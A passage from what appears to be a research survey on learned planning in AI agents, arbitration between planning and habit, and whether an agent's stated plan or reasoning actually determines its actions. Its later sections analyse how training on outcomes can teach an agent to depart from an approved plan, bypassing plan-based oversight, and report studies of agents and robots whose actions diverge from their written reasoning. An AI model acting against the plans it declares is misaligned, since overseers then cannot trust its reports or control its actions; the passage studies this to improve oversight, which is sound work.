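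The network was trained with a penalty of 0.1 per move, so it should score longer routes lower, but the strength of a route's signal doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A planner that emerges in training can therefore favour the right plans for a reason that fails in unusual situations.

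An engineer who finds no planner in the delivery robot's design therefore can't conclude that the robot doesn't plan. Training may have turned a network meant as a reactive policy into one that compares possible futures before it acts. We don't know how often this happens. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million adjustable numbers, and its grid-shaped memory suits a puzzle on a grid. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general agent learns to plan in a general environment.

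### Time to think

Extra time before the first move should help an agent that works out its plan while it acts, but make no difference to a purely reactive policy. When Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for five steps, the plan they read from its activity became steadily more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the plans appeared.

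Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six extra steps to compute raised its success rate by 4.7%. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where placing the first box too early blocks the rest. On the second kind, the agent without extra time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon. The cause of this short-sighted behaviour would not appear in training records, since the same network made the better choice when it had more time to compute.

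The agent had also learned to give itself more time to plan. At the start of some levels it walked in circles, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1, and its internal plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. An engineer who saw only its movements would probably have mistaken the circling for a fault.

### Having a plan without acting on it

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search procedure, but the network also looks ahead without it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a probe that predicts the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on selected puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) finds that the network considers moves up to about the seventh, which seems to be near its limit.

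Even so, the network sometimes finds the right move and plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of the network would have chosen. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output didn't. The network's lookahead still worked in these positions, and in 97.0% of them its value estimate favoured the correct move. The late layers had shifted towards safer play, and most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A planner can therefore look far enough ahead to find the right move and still play a different one because of a learned habit.

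In language models, too, information that could serve a plan often goes unused. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined what models store at a line break before they write the next line. Many stored information suitable for planning that line, but only Gemma-3-27B used what it had stored there. The others, including Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word before the break. Planning can also come and go within a task. On programming problems, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. (Whether a model's written reasoning determines its actions is a separate matter, which the section on overseeing plans takes up.)

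### Myopic traps

Wang and colleagues identified the traps in their fact-hopping task without running any agent. For each question, they listed every possible first hop and rated it both by the local score that the agent used and by the full map of the database, which showed whether the answer could still be reached and how many hops away it was. A hop counted as a myopic trap if it ranked near the top on the local score but led somewhere much worse than an available alternative. Every question had at least one good first hop, so an agent that fell into a trap could have avoided it.

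The researchers compared four rules for choosing a hop:

| Rule | First hop is a trap | Average step of first error | Recovers after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best-scoring next hop | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes instead of one, but it ranks them by the same local scores. It chose traps on the first hop even more often, so considering more options did not make up for poor scores. Simple lookahead added up the same scores over two simulated hops before choosing, which cut the trap rate by more than half. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 futures of up to three hops. A language model compares whole routes, and the results are used to update the values of the hops that led to them. FLARE's advantage over simple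 lookahead could come from any of these changes, so comparing simple lookahead with choosing the best-scoring next hop is the cleaner test of looking ahead.

Step-by-step choice has a high trap rate partly because of how the test defines a trap. A hop can be a trap only if it has a high local score, and the step-by-step rule picks the hop with the highest local score. The 55.6% therefore measures how often these scores mislead, not how often language models act short-sightedly in general. The planners also simulated hops with the database's true connections, an advantage few real agents have.

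Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that reasoning step by step is not planning. But they define reasoning as choosing the action with the best local score, and a model that writes out its thoughts can consider later consequences. Their own results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, support this. FLARE succeeded in 77.8% of cases, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded in 77.4% without a search procedure. Training on the results of whole episodes may have made that model's choices reflect late consequences, as a good critic does. The experiments also used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, models from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

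### A difference of degree

Planning and reacting may differ only in degree, a view that Van Seijen and colleagues partly share. They note that a binary label can stop being useful, and that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. In their grid world, the regret of the agent that made one value update per step fell between that of the full planner and that of the agents without a model. The lookahead rule has no sharp boundary either. With H = 1 and a perfect critic, a planner makes the same choices as a well-trained reactive policy. Each step added to H makes the planner rely less on the critic and more on the world model.

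The objection is a good reason not to sort agents into planners and reactors, but predicting a consequence at the moment of choice still differs in practice from having learned to avoid it in the past. The two may produce identical behavior until circumstances change. Suppose the depot fits the robot with a battery that drains twice as fast and enters the new rate in its world model. A planner that looks far enough ahead to predict the breakdown can change its choice on the next shift, while a reactive policy has to go through enough breakdowns to learn the new choice.

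Engineers can also measure this difference for a single decision, which suits agents that plan at some moments and react at others. They can change a consequence that the agent predicts j steps ahead, leave the critic unchanged, and see whether the agent's next action changes. The largest j at which the action changes is how far ahead the agent's predictions influence that decision. For the robot with H = 5, changing the predicted breakdown at step 8 would not affect whether it checks the battery.

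## How control passes between a planner and a reactive policy

An agent with both a planner and a reactive policy needs a way to decide which one chooses the next action. Neuroscientists call this arbitration and studied it in animals before engineers built it into machines. Two influential theories explain arbitration differently, but both predict that practice shifts control from planning to habit, the animal counterpart of a reactive policy.

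### The less uncertain system decides

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, model the brain as two learning systems. One plans by searching through possible futures, and the other stores a learned value for each action, as a critic does. Each system tracks how uncertain its values are, and the brain uses the value from the less uncertain one. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so a reward that arrives half the time is not uncertain to a system that knows the chance is exactly 50%.

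Early in training, the planner's predictions are more certain than the habit system's, because one new experience immediately changes its predictions for every state that leads there. The habit system has to pass the same information back one state at a time. Its predictions become more certain with practice, but practice doesn't remove the planner's search errors. The brain can't search every possible future, and each further step of search adds noise. For an action several steps from the reward, the habit system's predictions therefore end up more certain.

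The model also reproduces two exceptions that researchers had found in rats, in which planning keeps control even after long training. The first is entering a food tray after pressing a lever. Entering the tray is only one step from the food, so evaluating it takes little search. The evidence for this exception is thin, since the difference in tray entries was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of animals. The second exception occurs when two actions lead to two different foods. The rat then divides its experience among more actions, so its habit values stay uncertain.

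In this account, habit and planning pursue the same reward, and relying on habit is sensible whenever its stored values are more accurate than the planner's estimates.

### Whether thinking is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, start from the fact that planning takes time. In their model, an animal plans only if

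value of the information > average reward per unit of time × time spent planning.

The left-hand side is the expected gain from learning an action's true value, which is positive only if learning it could change the animal's choice. The right-hand side is the reward the animal could have earned in the meantime.

Suppose the delivery robot can leave the depot by a ramp, which is worth 5, or by a lift, which its reactive policy treats as equally likely to be worth 2 or 7. The lift averages 4.5, so without planning the robot takes the ramp. Planning would reveal the lift's true value. Half the time this is 7 and the robot gains 2 by switching, and otherwise it still takes the ramp, so the information is worth 1 on average. If the robot normally earns 0.1 per step and planning takes five steps, it forgoes 0.5 by planning, which is worthwhile. If it earns 0.3 per step, it forgoes 1.5 and should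 react instead, so a robot that earns reward faster should plan less even when its choices matter just as much.

Practice makes the habit system's estimates more precise and separates good actions from bad, so the information from planning becomes less valuable. In simulations of the lever task, the model still planned after 40 rewarded trials but had stopped after about 100. When two levers led to equally valued foods, it was still planning after 240 trials because the estimates for the two levers still overlapped. Rats given that choice also remained sensitive to a change in the value of one food. If one food is clearly better, Keramati and colleagues predict that habit takes over, but in the model of Daw and colleagues the value of the other action does not affect arbitration.

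Response times fit the idea that planning takes time. Rats at a maze junction pause and look from one path to the other, and they do this less after long training.

The rule can leave a machine relying on habit when it should plan, because it calculates the value of planning entirely from the habit system's own estimates. It also assumes that the planner has perfect information. Information available only to the planner, such as the spoken instructions in Keramati and colleagues' example, doesn't change the habit system's estimates. The same could happen with the faster-draining battery from the previous section, because only the planner's world model contains the new rate. Planning would lead the robot to check the battery, but the robot wouldn't plan if the reactive policy's estimates had little uncertainty.

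### Shifting the balance in living brains

*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) tested whether disrupting this brain region changes the balance between planning and habit. Its 25 subjects made two choices per trial. Each first option led to its own pair of second options 70% of the time and to the other pair otherwise. Suppose someone picks option A, gets the pair that usually follows option B, and wins. Habit favours picking A again because A came before a reward, while planning favours B because it is more likely to lead back to the winning pair.

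The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left or right side of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, or a control site at the top of the head. Planning influenced people's choices less after disruption of the right side than after stimulation of the control site, while the influence of habit did not change significantly. But the effects of disrupting the right and left sides did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence that this area supports planning than that the right side has a special role.

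In rodents, disrupting brain areas involved in habit returns control to planning. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum suppressed habitual responses and restored goal-directed ones. *Investigating habits* describes rats that, after long training, kept running to a food they no longer wanted. Silencing part of their infralimbic cortex during the runs cut these visits by about half, so they could still plan after the habit had formed.

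The predicted effect of practice has weaker support in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that extensive training did not make people less sensitive to a change in an outcome's value. *The evaluation of devaluation* also found no effect of training and argues that flaws in the usual test can make goal-directed actions look like habits. In an experiment reported in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019), people tended to plan more when a task offered more options, but they fell back on habit when its outcomes were also hard to predict.

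### A chooser that learns when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a separate component to choose between a planner and a reactive policy in simulated agents. At each decision, the component either uses the reactive policy's next action or has the planner produce a short, medium or long plan, which the agent carries out in full without looking again. The only aim is to reach a goal in the least time.

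The planner has a perfect model of the environment and uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route to a goal, with a limit on search depth. The reactive policy consists of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the 20 tasks in each environment. The spread of their outputs measures uncertainty, because the networks tend to agree in familiar situations. The chooser receives this measure, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, each for the last four decisions. Its inputs exclude the situation itself, because unfamiliar situations could then mislead it as they do the reactive policy.

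Every action takes 1 unit of time, and a plan of k steps takes a further αk units to compute. With α = 0.5, a ten-step plan therefore takes 5 units to compute. The reactive policy does not plan but may take a detour, so it is faster if its expected detour is shorter than 5 steps. With α = 0.1, the same plan would take only 1 unit to compute, so planning would be faster if the expected detour were longer than 1 step.

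The table shows the average score in each environment. The score is the negative of the total time. The last column gives the share of the chooser's decisions that went to the reactive policy.

| Environment | Chooser | Always react | Short plans | Medium plans | Long plans | Reactive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (push three boxes onto targets) | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 | 44.4% |
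| DoorKey (fetch a key and unlock a door) | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 | 23.8% |
| Fetch (move a robot arm around obstacles) | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 | 77.0% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 | 51.1% |
| Navigation (steer freely around obstacles) | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 | 20.0% |

The chooser beat every fixed strategy in all five environments, though only narrowly in Navigation and DoorKey. In Box Push, a simplified version of Sokoban, always making short plans was worse than never planning, because five steps of search were usually too few to find a solution and each plan still counted against the agent. The chooser mixed reactive steps with long plans and never made medium ones, although always making medium plans was the best fixed strategy.

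Labiosa and Hanna compared the chooser only with fixed strategies. A simple rule, such as planning whenever uncertainty exceeds a threshold, might have done as well, so the results are stronger evidence for switching than for learning when to switch. Without the uncertainty measure, the average score across the environments fell from −24.1 to −36.8, and without the record of earlier decisions it fell to −43.5.

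The chooser also picked the reactive policy more often when more of the tasks were familiar and when planning took more effort. A little random error in the agent's movements raised the reactive policy's share from about 45% to 70%, mainly by replacing long plans, in which errors have more time to build up.

In the last experiment, the reactive policy kept learning. Labiosa and Hanna recorded the actions the planner chose during training and repeatedly trained the four networks to imitate them. The networks' uncertainty fell, and the chooser called the planner less and less often until the agents acted fully reactively. This happened in all three environments in the experiment: Box Push, DoorKey and Maze.

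Full reactive control was the best outcome here because the agents no longer spent time on planning. But low uncertainty shows only that the four networks agree, which they will also do if they have all copied the same mistake. The planner's perfect world model largely prevented such mistakes in this experiment. Labiosa and Hanna also leave open whether the chooser would return control to the planner if the reactive policy got worse.

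### Copying the planner into the policy

Distillation trains a fast policy to reproduce the choices of a slower planner. A planner that can train the policy this way may not need to compete with it for control, because the policy will do what the planner would have done. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* raises the possibility that planning in animals also trains habits instead of overruling them.

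In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced expert iteration, an influential form of distillation, and tested it on the board game Hex. DeepMind's AlphaZero applied a similar scheme to chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests moves for a position, and a search explores the most promising ones. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggested, so training adjusts the network to match the search. If the search tries one move 80% of the time and another 20%, the network learns to give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The next search starts from these improved suggestions, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero still searched when it played games after training, so distillation gave the planner better suggestions to start from, but the planner still chose the moves.

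Several recent methods for controlling simulated bodies use the same loop. *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them: TD-MPC2, BMPC and the paper's own method, BOOM. In each, the policy suggests actions, and the planner samples many variations and scores them by the lookahead rule from the previous section. The planner then averages the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The methods differ in how they train the policy. TD-MPC2 trains it to choose actions that the critic rates highly, BMPC trains it only to imitate the planner, and BOOM combines the two.

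### When the planner gathers the training data

Training the policy on the critic's estimates alone causes a problem called actor divergence. The planner chooses the actions during training, so the critic learns from their results. The policy might choose different actions, for which the critic has little or no data. The critic tends to overestimate the value of these actions, and the policy shifts towards them because it is trained to maximize the critic's estimates.

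If the delivery robot's planner always checks the battery when it is low, the training data contain no breakdowns from skipped checks. But they do contain mornings when the battery was full and skipping the check earned a reward of 1 and did no harm. If the critic generalizes from those mornings, it rates skipping as worth 1 on a low battery too, and the policy learns to skip. While the planner is in control, the robot keeps checking and no breakdown corrects the critic, so the fault appears only once the policy takes over.

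BOOM adds an imitation term to the policy's objective. For each stored action aᵢ, which the planner took in state sᵢ, training maximizes

critic's value of the policy's own action + λ × Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy would have taken the planner's action, and λ sets the strength of imitation. The method needs only the actions the planner took, not the probabilities with which it chose them, which are impractical to calculate because of the planner's averaging.

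The weight wᵢ grows exponentially with the critic's value for the stored action. Two actions with values of 2 and 0, for example, have weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The policy can therefore learn less from poor choices that the planner made early in training. An inaccurate critic could also distort these weights, but it only rates actions that appear in the data, where its estimates are most reliable. For the robot, the imitation term favours checking because the planner checked on every low-battery morning, but this term outweighs the critic's mistaken value for skipping only if λ is large enough.

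Zhan and colleagues tested the methods on 14 difficult movement tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. The table shows average returns.

| Method | How the policy learns | DeepMind Control Suite (7 tasks) | Humanoid-Bench (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | From the critic | 745.6 | 338.8 |
| BMPC | By imitating the planner | 835.8 | 511.7 |
| BOOM | Both | 877.7 | 820.6 |

BOOM had the highest return on every task, although each figure comes from only three training runs. BMPC also updates its stored actions with the latest planner, so comparing it with BOOM doesn't isolate the effect of adding the critic. Because the planner chooses the actions at test time, the returns show that a better-aligned policy helps the planner, but not how well the policy would act alone.

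### Slow guidance for a fast controller

Many robots now use a large, slow model to interpret the scene and the instruction, and a small, fast one to move the body. The slow model is often not strictly a planner, because it does not have to compare possible futures. The two models still raise a similar question about how control passes between them, because the robot takes many actions between updates from the slow one.

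*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene changes about once a second, while reactive control needs 20 to 50 updates a second. It also describes an earlier system, Helix. *Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds the fast controller from the last layers of the slow model. In *ZimaBlue* (Joy Future Academy, 2026), the slow model learns to predict video of what will happen next.

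| System | Slow model | Fast controller | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 updates a second | 80 million parameters, 200 updates a second | One list of numbers of fixed length |
| Fast-in-Slow | One update for every four of the fast controller | 117.7 actions a second, predicted in groups of eight | Features from a middle layer |
| ZimaBlue | 5 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters, 30 updates a second | Stored features from several layers |
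| Leap-VLA | One update every 0.5 to 2 seconds in the main tests | New actions every 0.5 seconds, carried out at 20 a second | Stored features and their age |

The planner usually sends the fast controller a set of internal numbers instead of a readable plan. (The section on overseeing plans covers robots whose actions depart from their stated reasoning.) The controller also receives its own current information, such as camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.

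Yang and colleagues measured the effect of guidance getting old. They used simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, with 500 attempts for each figure. Each row of the table adds one ingredient to the training in the row above.

| Training of the controller | Guidance every 0.2 s | Every 1 s | Every 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| With frequently updated guidance only | 97.5% | 82.9% | 61.4% |
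| Old guidance added | – | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Controller also told the guidance's age | – | 94.5% | 92.9% |
| Parts of old images also hidden | – | 95.9% | 95.5% |

When the planner updated its guidance every two seconds, the guidance was on average only about 0.75 seconds old when the controller used it, yet more than a third of attempts failed. Most of these failures came from a mismatch with training, since training the controller on old guidance by itself raised success from 61.4% to 91.8%.

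Yang and colleagues explain that the controller learns to rely on fresh images when they conflict with old guidance. This makes the robot more reliable, but it may also reduce the slow model's influence over the robot's actions. The tests don't show how quickly the robot would respond if the slow model changed its instructions, because each task's goal stayed the same. At 20 actions a second, a robot that gets new guidance every two seconds takes 40 actions before a correction can arrive.

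### How the planner's share shrinks

Training can reduce the share of decisions that pass through the planner even if the agent's components and the rule for choosing between them stay the same. Suppose a plan takes 5 units of time to compute, and a chooser requests one only when the reactive policy's expected detour would take longer than that. If the expected detour is 8 units, the chooser requests a plan. Once imitation has cut the detour to 2 units, the chooser uses the reactive policy.

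A planner can also lose control because it gives far-sighted advice. Suppose the delivery robot's chooser is rewarded only for fast delivery, while its planner takes the whole shift into account. If the robot reacts, it leaves at once, delivers after 20 steps and breaks down later in the shift. If it plans, it spends 5 steps thinking and 15 checking and recharging, delivers after 40 and avoids the breakdown. The chooser's reward doesn't include the breakdown, because it happens after delivery. The chooser therefore scores −20 for reacting and −40 for planning, so it learns to avoid the planner on the mornings when planning would prevent a breakdown. Training the chooser on the same return as the planner would remove this conflict. Labiosa and Hanna's agents did not have it, because their planner and chooser both aimed to reach the goal quickly.

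Engineers can detect a shift in control by recording which component chose each action, but they have to decide whether to count decisions or steps. A decision to react covers one step, while a decision to plan may cover fifteen. An agent that reacts in half of its decisions and makes fifteen-step plans in the other half takes about 94% of its steps under a plan. An overall share can also hide which component makes the few decisions that matter most, such as whether to leave on a low battery.

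The planner can make a small share of the decisions without causing a problem, because a well-distilled policy may choose what the planner would have chosen. But a small share limits any safeguard that examines only plans. If the planner handles 60% of low-battery departures early in training and 5% at the end, a reviewer who reads every plan will miss 95% of those departures in the finished robot.

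## Overseeing plans: does the stated plan determine the action?

A supervisor who wants to stop the delivery robot from skipping its battery check could read its plan every morning and reject any plan that leaves the check out. This works only if the robot then does what it planned. The argument that checking plans is not enough runs as follows:

- The overseer sees the plan but not the process that selects the action.
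- An action can depart from the plan or arise without it.
- Training rewards the result, whatever route led to it.
- An agent can therefore earn more reward through behaviour that never passes through the plan.

The outcome is a bypass: the harm that the oversight should prevent happens even though the overseen component passed its checks.

Suppose the supervisor approves only plans that include the check, and the robot skips it anyway with probability p. If training stops counting reward at delivery, a low-battery morning is worth 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p on average. Reward rises with p, so training teaches the robot to skip the check even though its plans still include it. If training also counts the breakdown, the average return is −9p, and training teaches the robot to check with or without a supervisor. The supervisor is therefore needed most when the reward is wrong, but that is also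 when training teaches the robot to depart from the approved plan. The robot doesn't have to deceive anyone for this to happen, because approval affects what it writes and reward affects how it moves.

Engineers can measure how much a plan affects the robot's action by changing only the plan. The effect is the probability that the robot performs the check when the plan includes it, minus the probability when the plan omits it. If these are 95% and 90%, the robot is fairly safe, but approving its plans adds almost nothing to that safety.

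### Plans that people give to coding agents

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, change the code, and validate the change. The researchers ran four models with this plan, with no plan, with the plan repeated every five steps, and with five variants that removed, added or moved a phase.

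The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share that came in the right order, and a fidelity term that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds and changes the code but never tests anything misses half the plan. It gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.63, or 63%. The table shows average scores in runs that fixed the fault.

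| Plan given to the agent | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| No reproduction of the fault | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| No validation | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Code changed before the fault is reproduced | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
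| Summary added at the end | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

In runs that failed, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.34 and 0.63, partly because it often produced malformed commands and stopped early.

A high score doesn't show that the plan caused the behaviour. Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs, and GPT-5 mini went through most of the phases, probably because they had learned this routine in training. When the plan told Devstral-small to change the code before reproducing the fault, it often reproduced the fault first.

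Conversely, DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet its success rate fell sharply when the researchers removed the plan. The plan evidently helped the model in some way other than by determining its steps.

Some departures from the plan were also improvements. Each model consistently fixed between 4 and 16 faults only when it had no plan. With the standard plan, it wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to pass it. An overseer who strictly enforced the plan would have prevented those repairs.

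Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as the record of their work grows. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average, though that comparison covers only 31 tasks.

### Plans that agents write themselves

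A supervisor who approves an agent's plan needs to know whether the agent follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A rule-based program counted a plan as preserved if every step it could check occurred in the declared order, even if the agent took extra actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that preserved the plan.

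| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Longer plans were preserved less often. On Mind2Web, the Qwen model preserved 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. This decline could occur even if the model were just as likely to follow each step of a long plan as of a short one. A constant 77% chance of carrying out each step in order would give about 31%, 18% and 10% at the middle of each range. Even a modest chance of departing from the plan at each step can therefore make a long plan a poor guide to what the agent will do.

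The exact percentages are uncertain, because judging whether a run preserved a plan is hard even for people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human judges agreed at only 0.35 on a sample of household tasks, and the program agreed with them at 0.31 and 0.34. But when Liu and colleagues checked their labels for single actions, such as editing code or running a new test, two people and the program agreed at 0.99.

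Many agents leave a complete log of their actions, so showing the overseer only the plan is often a design choice. But a log helps most when the overseer is looking for one definite action, such as reading the battery gauge. It is much easier to dispute whether a whole run followed a whole plan.

The quality of a plan was also a poor predictor of success. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans for ALFWorld from 0 to 3. When DeepSeek-V4 acted freely, its plans averaged 2.84 and it completed 48% of the tasks. With a method that tried several plans and kept the best result, its plans averaged only 2.53, but it completed 91%. Across individual tasks, the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans had high grades, which limits the correlation, but a supervisor reading such plans would also have trouble telling which ones will succeed.

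The researchers also replaced the free-running agent with software that imposed the plan's structure. One version, which split the task into subgoals and gave them to the agent in order, raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 48% to 84%. The software guaranteed the order of the steps but not their completion. The agent finished 81% of the planned units within its budget, and the whole plan in 37% of tasks.

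### Right reasoning, wrong action

An agent can also work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 language model. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could from a row of buttons with unknown average payoffs. The researchers asked it to use the upper confidence bound, a rule that scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the model has tried less. It had to write out the scores and then press the highest-scoring button.

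The agent's calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The chess network in the section on planning similarly found a winning move but played a safer one.

When the agent departed from its written calculation, it tended to favor immediate reward. Pressing a familiar button gives reward now, while trying a new one helps mainly through what the agent learns for later presses. The agent included this later benefit in its calculation but mostly ignored it when choosing a button, so a supervisor who read only the calculation would have thought the agent was far-sighted.

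Schmied and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning narrows the gap. They trained only the smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how much training would narrow the gap they measured in the largest version. Training made the smallest model explore more, raising the share of buttons it tried by 12%.

### Robots that write before they move

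Some robots now write a short text about the scene and the next step before they produce motor commands. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy to move household objects with a simulated robot arm. On familiar tasks, its written plans were correct 100% of the time and most of its failures came from the movements, so a supervisor who read every plan would not have caught those failures. In one example, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

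Written reasoning can help a robot without explaining the robot's actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. They first compared versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often predicted a path closer to the human driver's even when its written reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

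They then trained their own driving model and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge five links in each answer: whether the description fitted the camera image, the justification fitted the description, the chosen manoeuvre fitted the justification, and the path fitted both the manoeuvre and the justification. The model was trained on scenes from the United States, and the table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

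| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of annotated human driving | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on path error | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on path error and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding only the path made the text more consistent, although more than half of the answers still had a broken link. Adding a reward for consistency increased consistency further but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini also supplied the labels for the critic that rewarded consistency, so part of the gain may reflect the particular way Gemini labels consistency.

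Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness. A model could derive both its text and its path from the camera image, without either influencing the other, and the two would usually agree. They would disagree in unusual scenes, where agreement matters most. To test this, the researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one, a model trained only on path error wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. The model trained for consistency gave a suitable explanation and a matching path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained on path error. These are too few to establish an advantage.

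### Correcting the text and watching the robot

A stronger test changes the text but not the scene. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes new reasoning before every ten steps of movement. Its ten simulated tasks shared one tabletop scene, so the policy couldn't tell from the camera image alone which task to do. In some runs, the researchers replaced the object in the instruction, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". The policy then normally reasoned about the wrong object too. In the decisive condition, the researchers kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the policy would have written for the correct one.

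| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |

Correcting the text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 points. Since only the inserted text still named the intended goal, the robot's actions must have depended on it. The improvement is a direct measurement of the plan's large effect, as defined above.

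The corrected runs still fell 38 points short of normal performance, well beyond the 5 to 15 points the researchers had predicted before the experiment. One likely reason is that the policy reads the instruction again when it produces its movements, so the wrong instruction can affect them without passing through the reasoning. The conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or the way the researchers inserted the reasoning, may also have lowered performance.

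How much the reasoning text matters depends on the task and the model. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene made more of the goal clear, naming the wrong objects in the reasoning lowered the score by only 3 to 6 points, compared with 19 points on these ten tasks in the same set of measurements. Trinh and colleagues also cite an earlier test of a different policy, GraspVLA, using reasoning that didn't match its instruction. The policy carried out the task described in the reasoning in 94% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

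### What rewarding results does to reasoning

The argument also assumes that training on results does not dictate how a model reaches them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to reason before answering and rewarded only the answer. Their main results come from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle.

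They measured the causal importance of the reasoning by cutting it off after each token and making the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability of its final answer after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T tokens, the score is

(1/T) × Σ D(pₖ, p_T),

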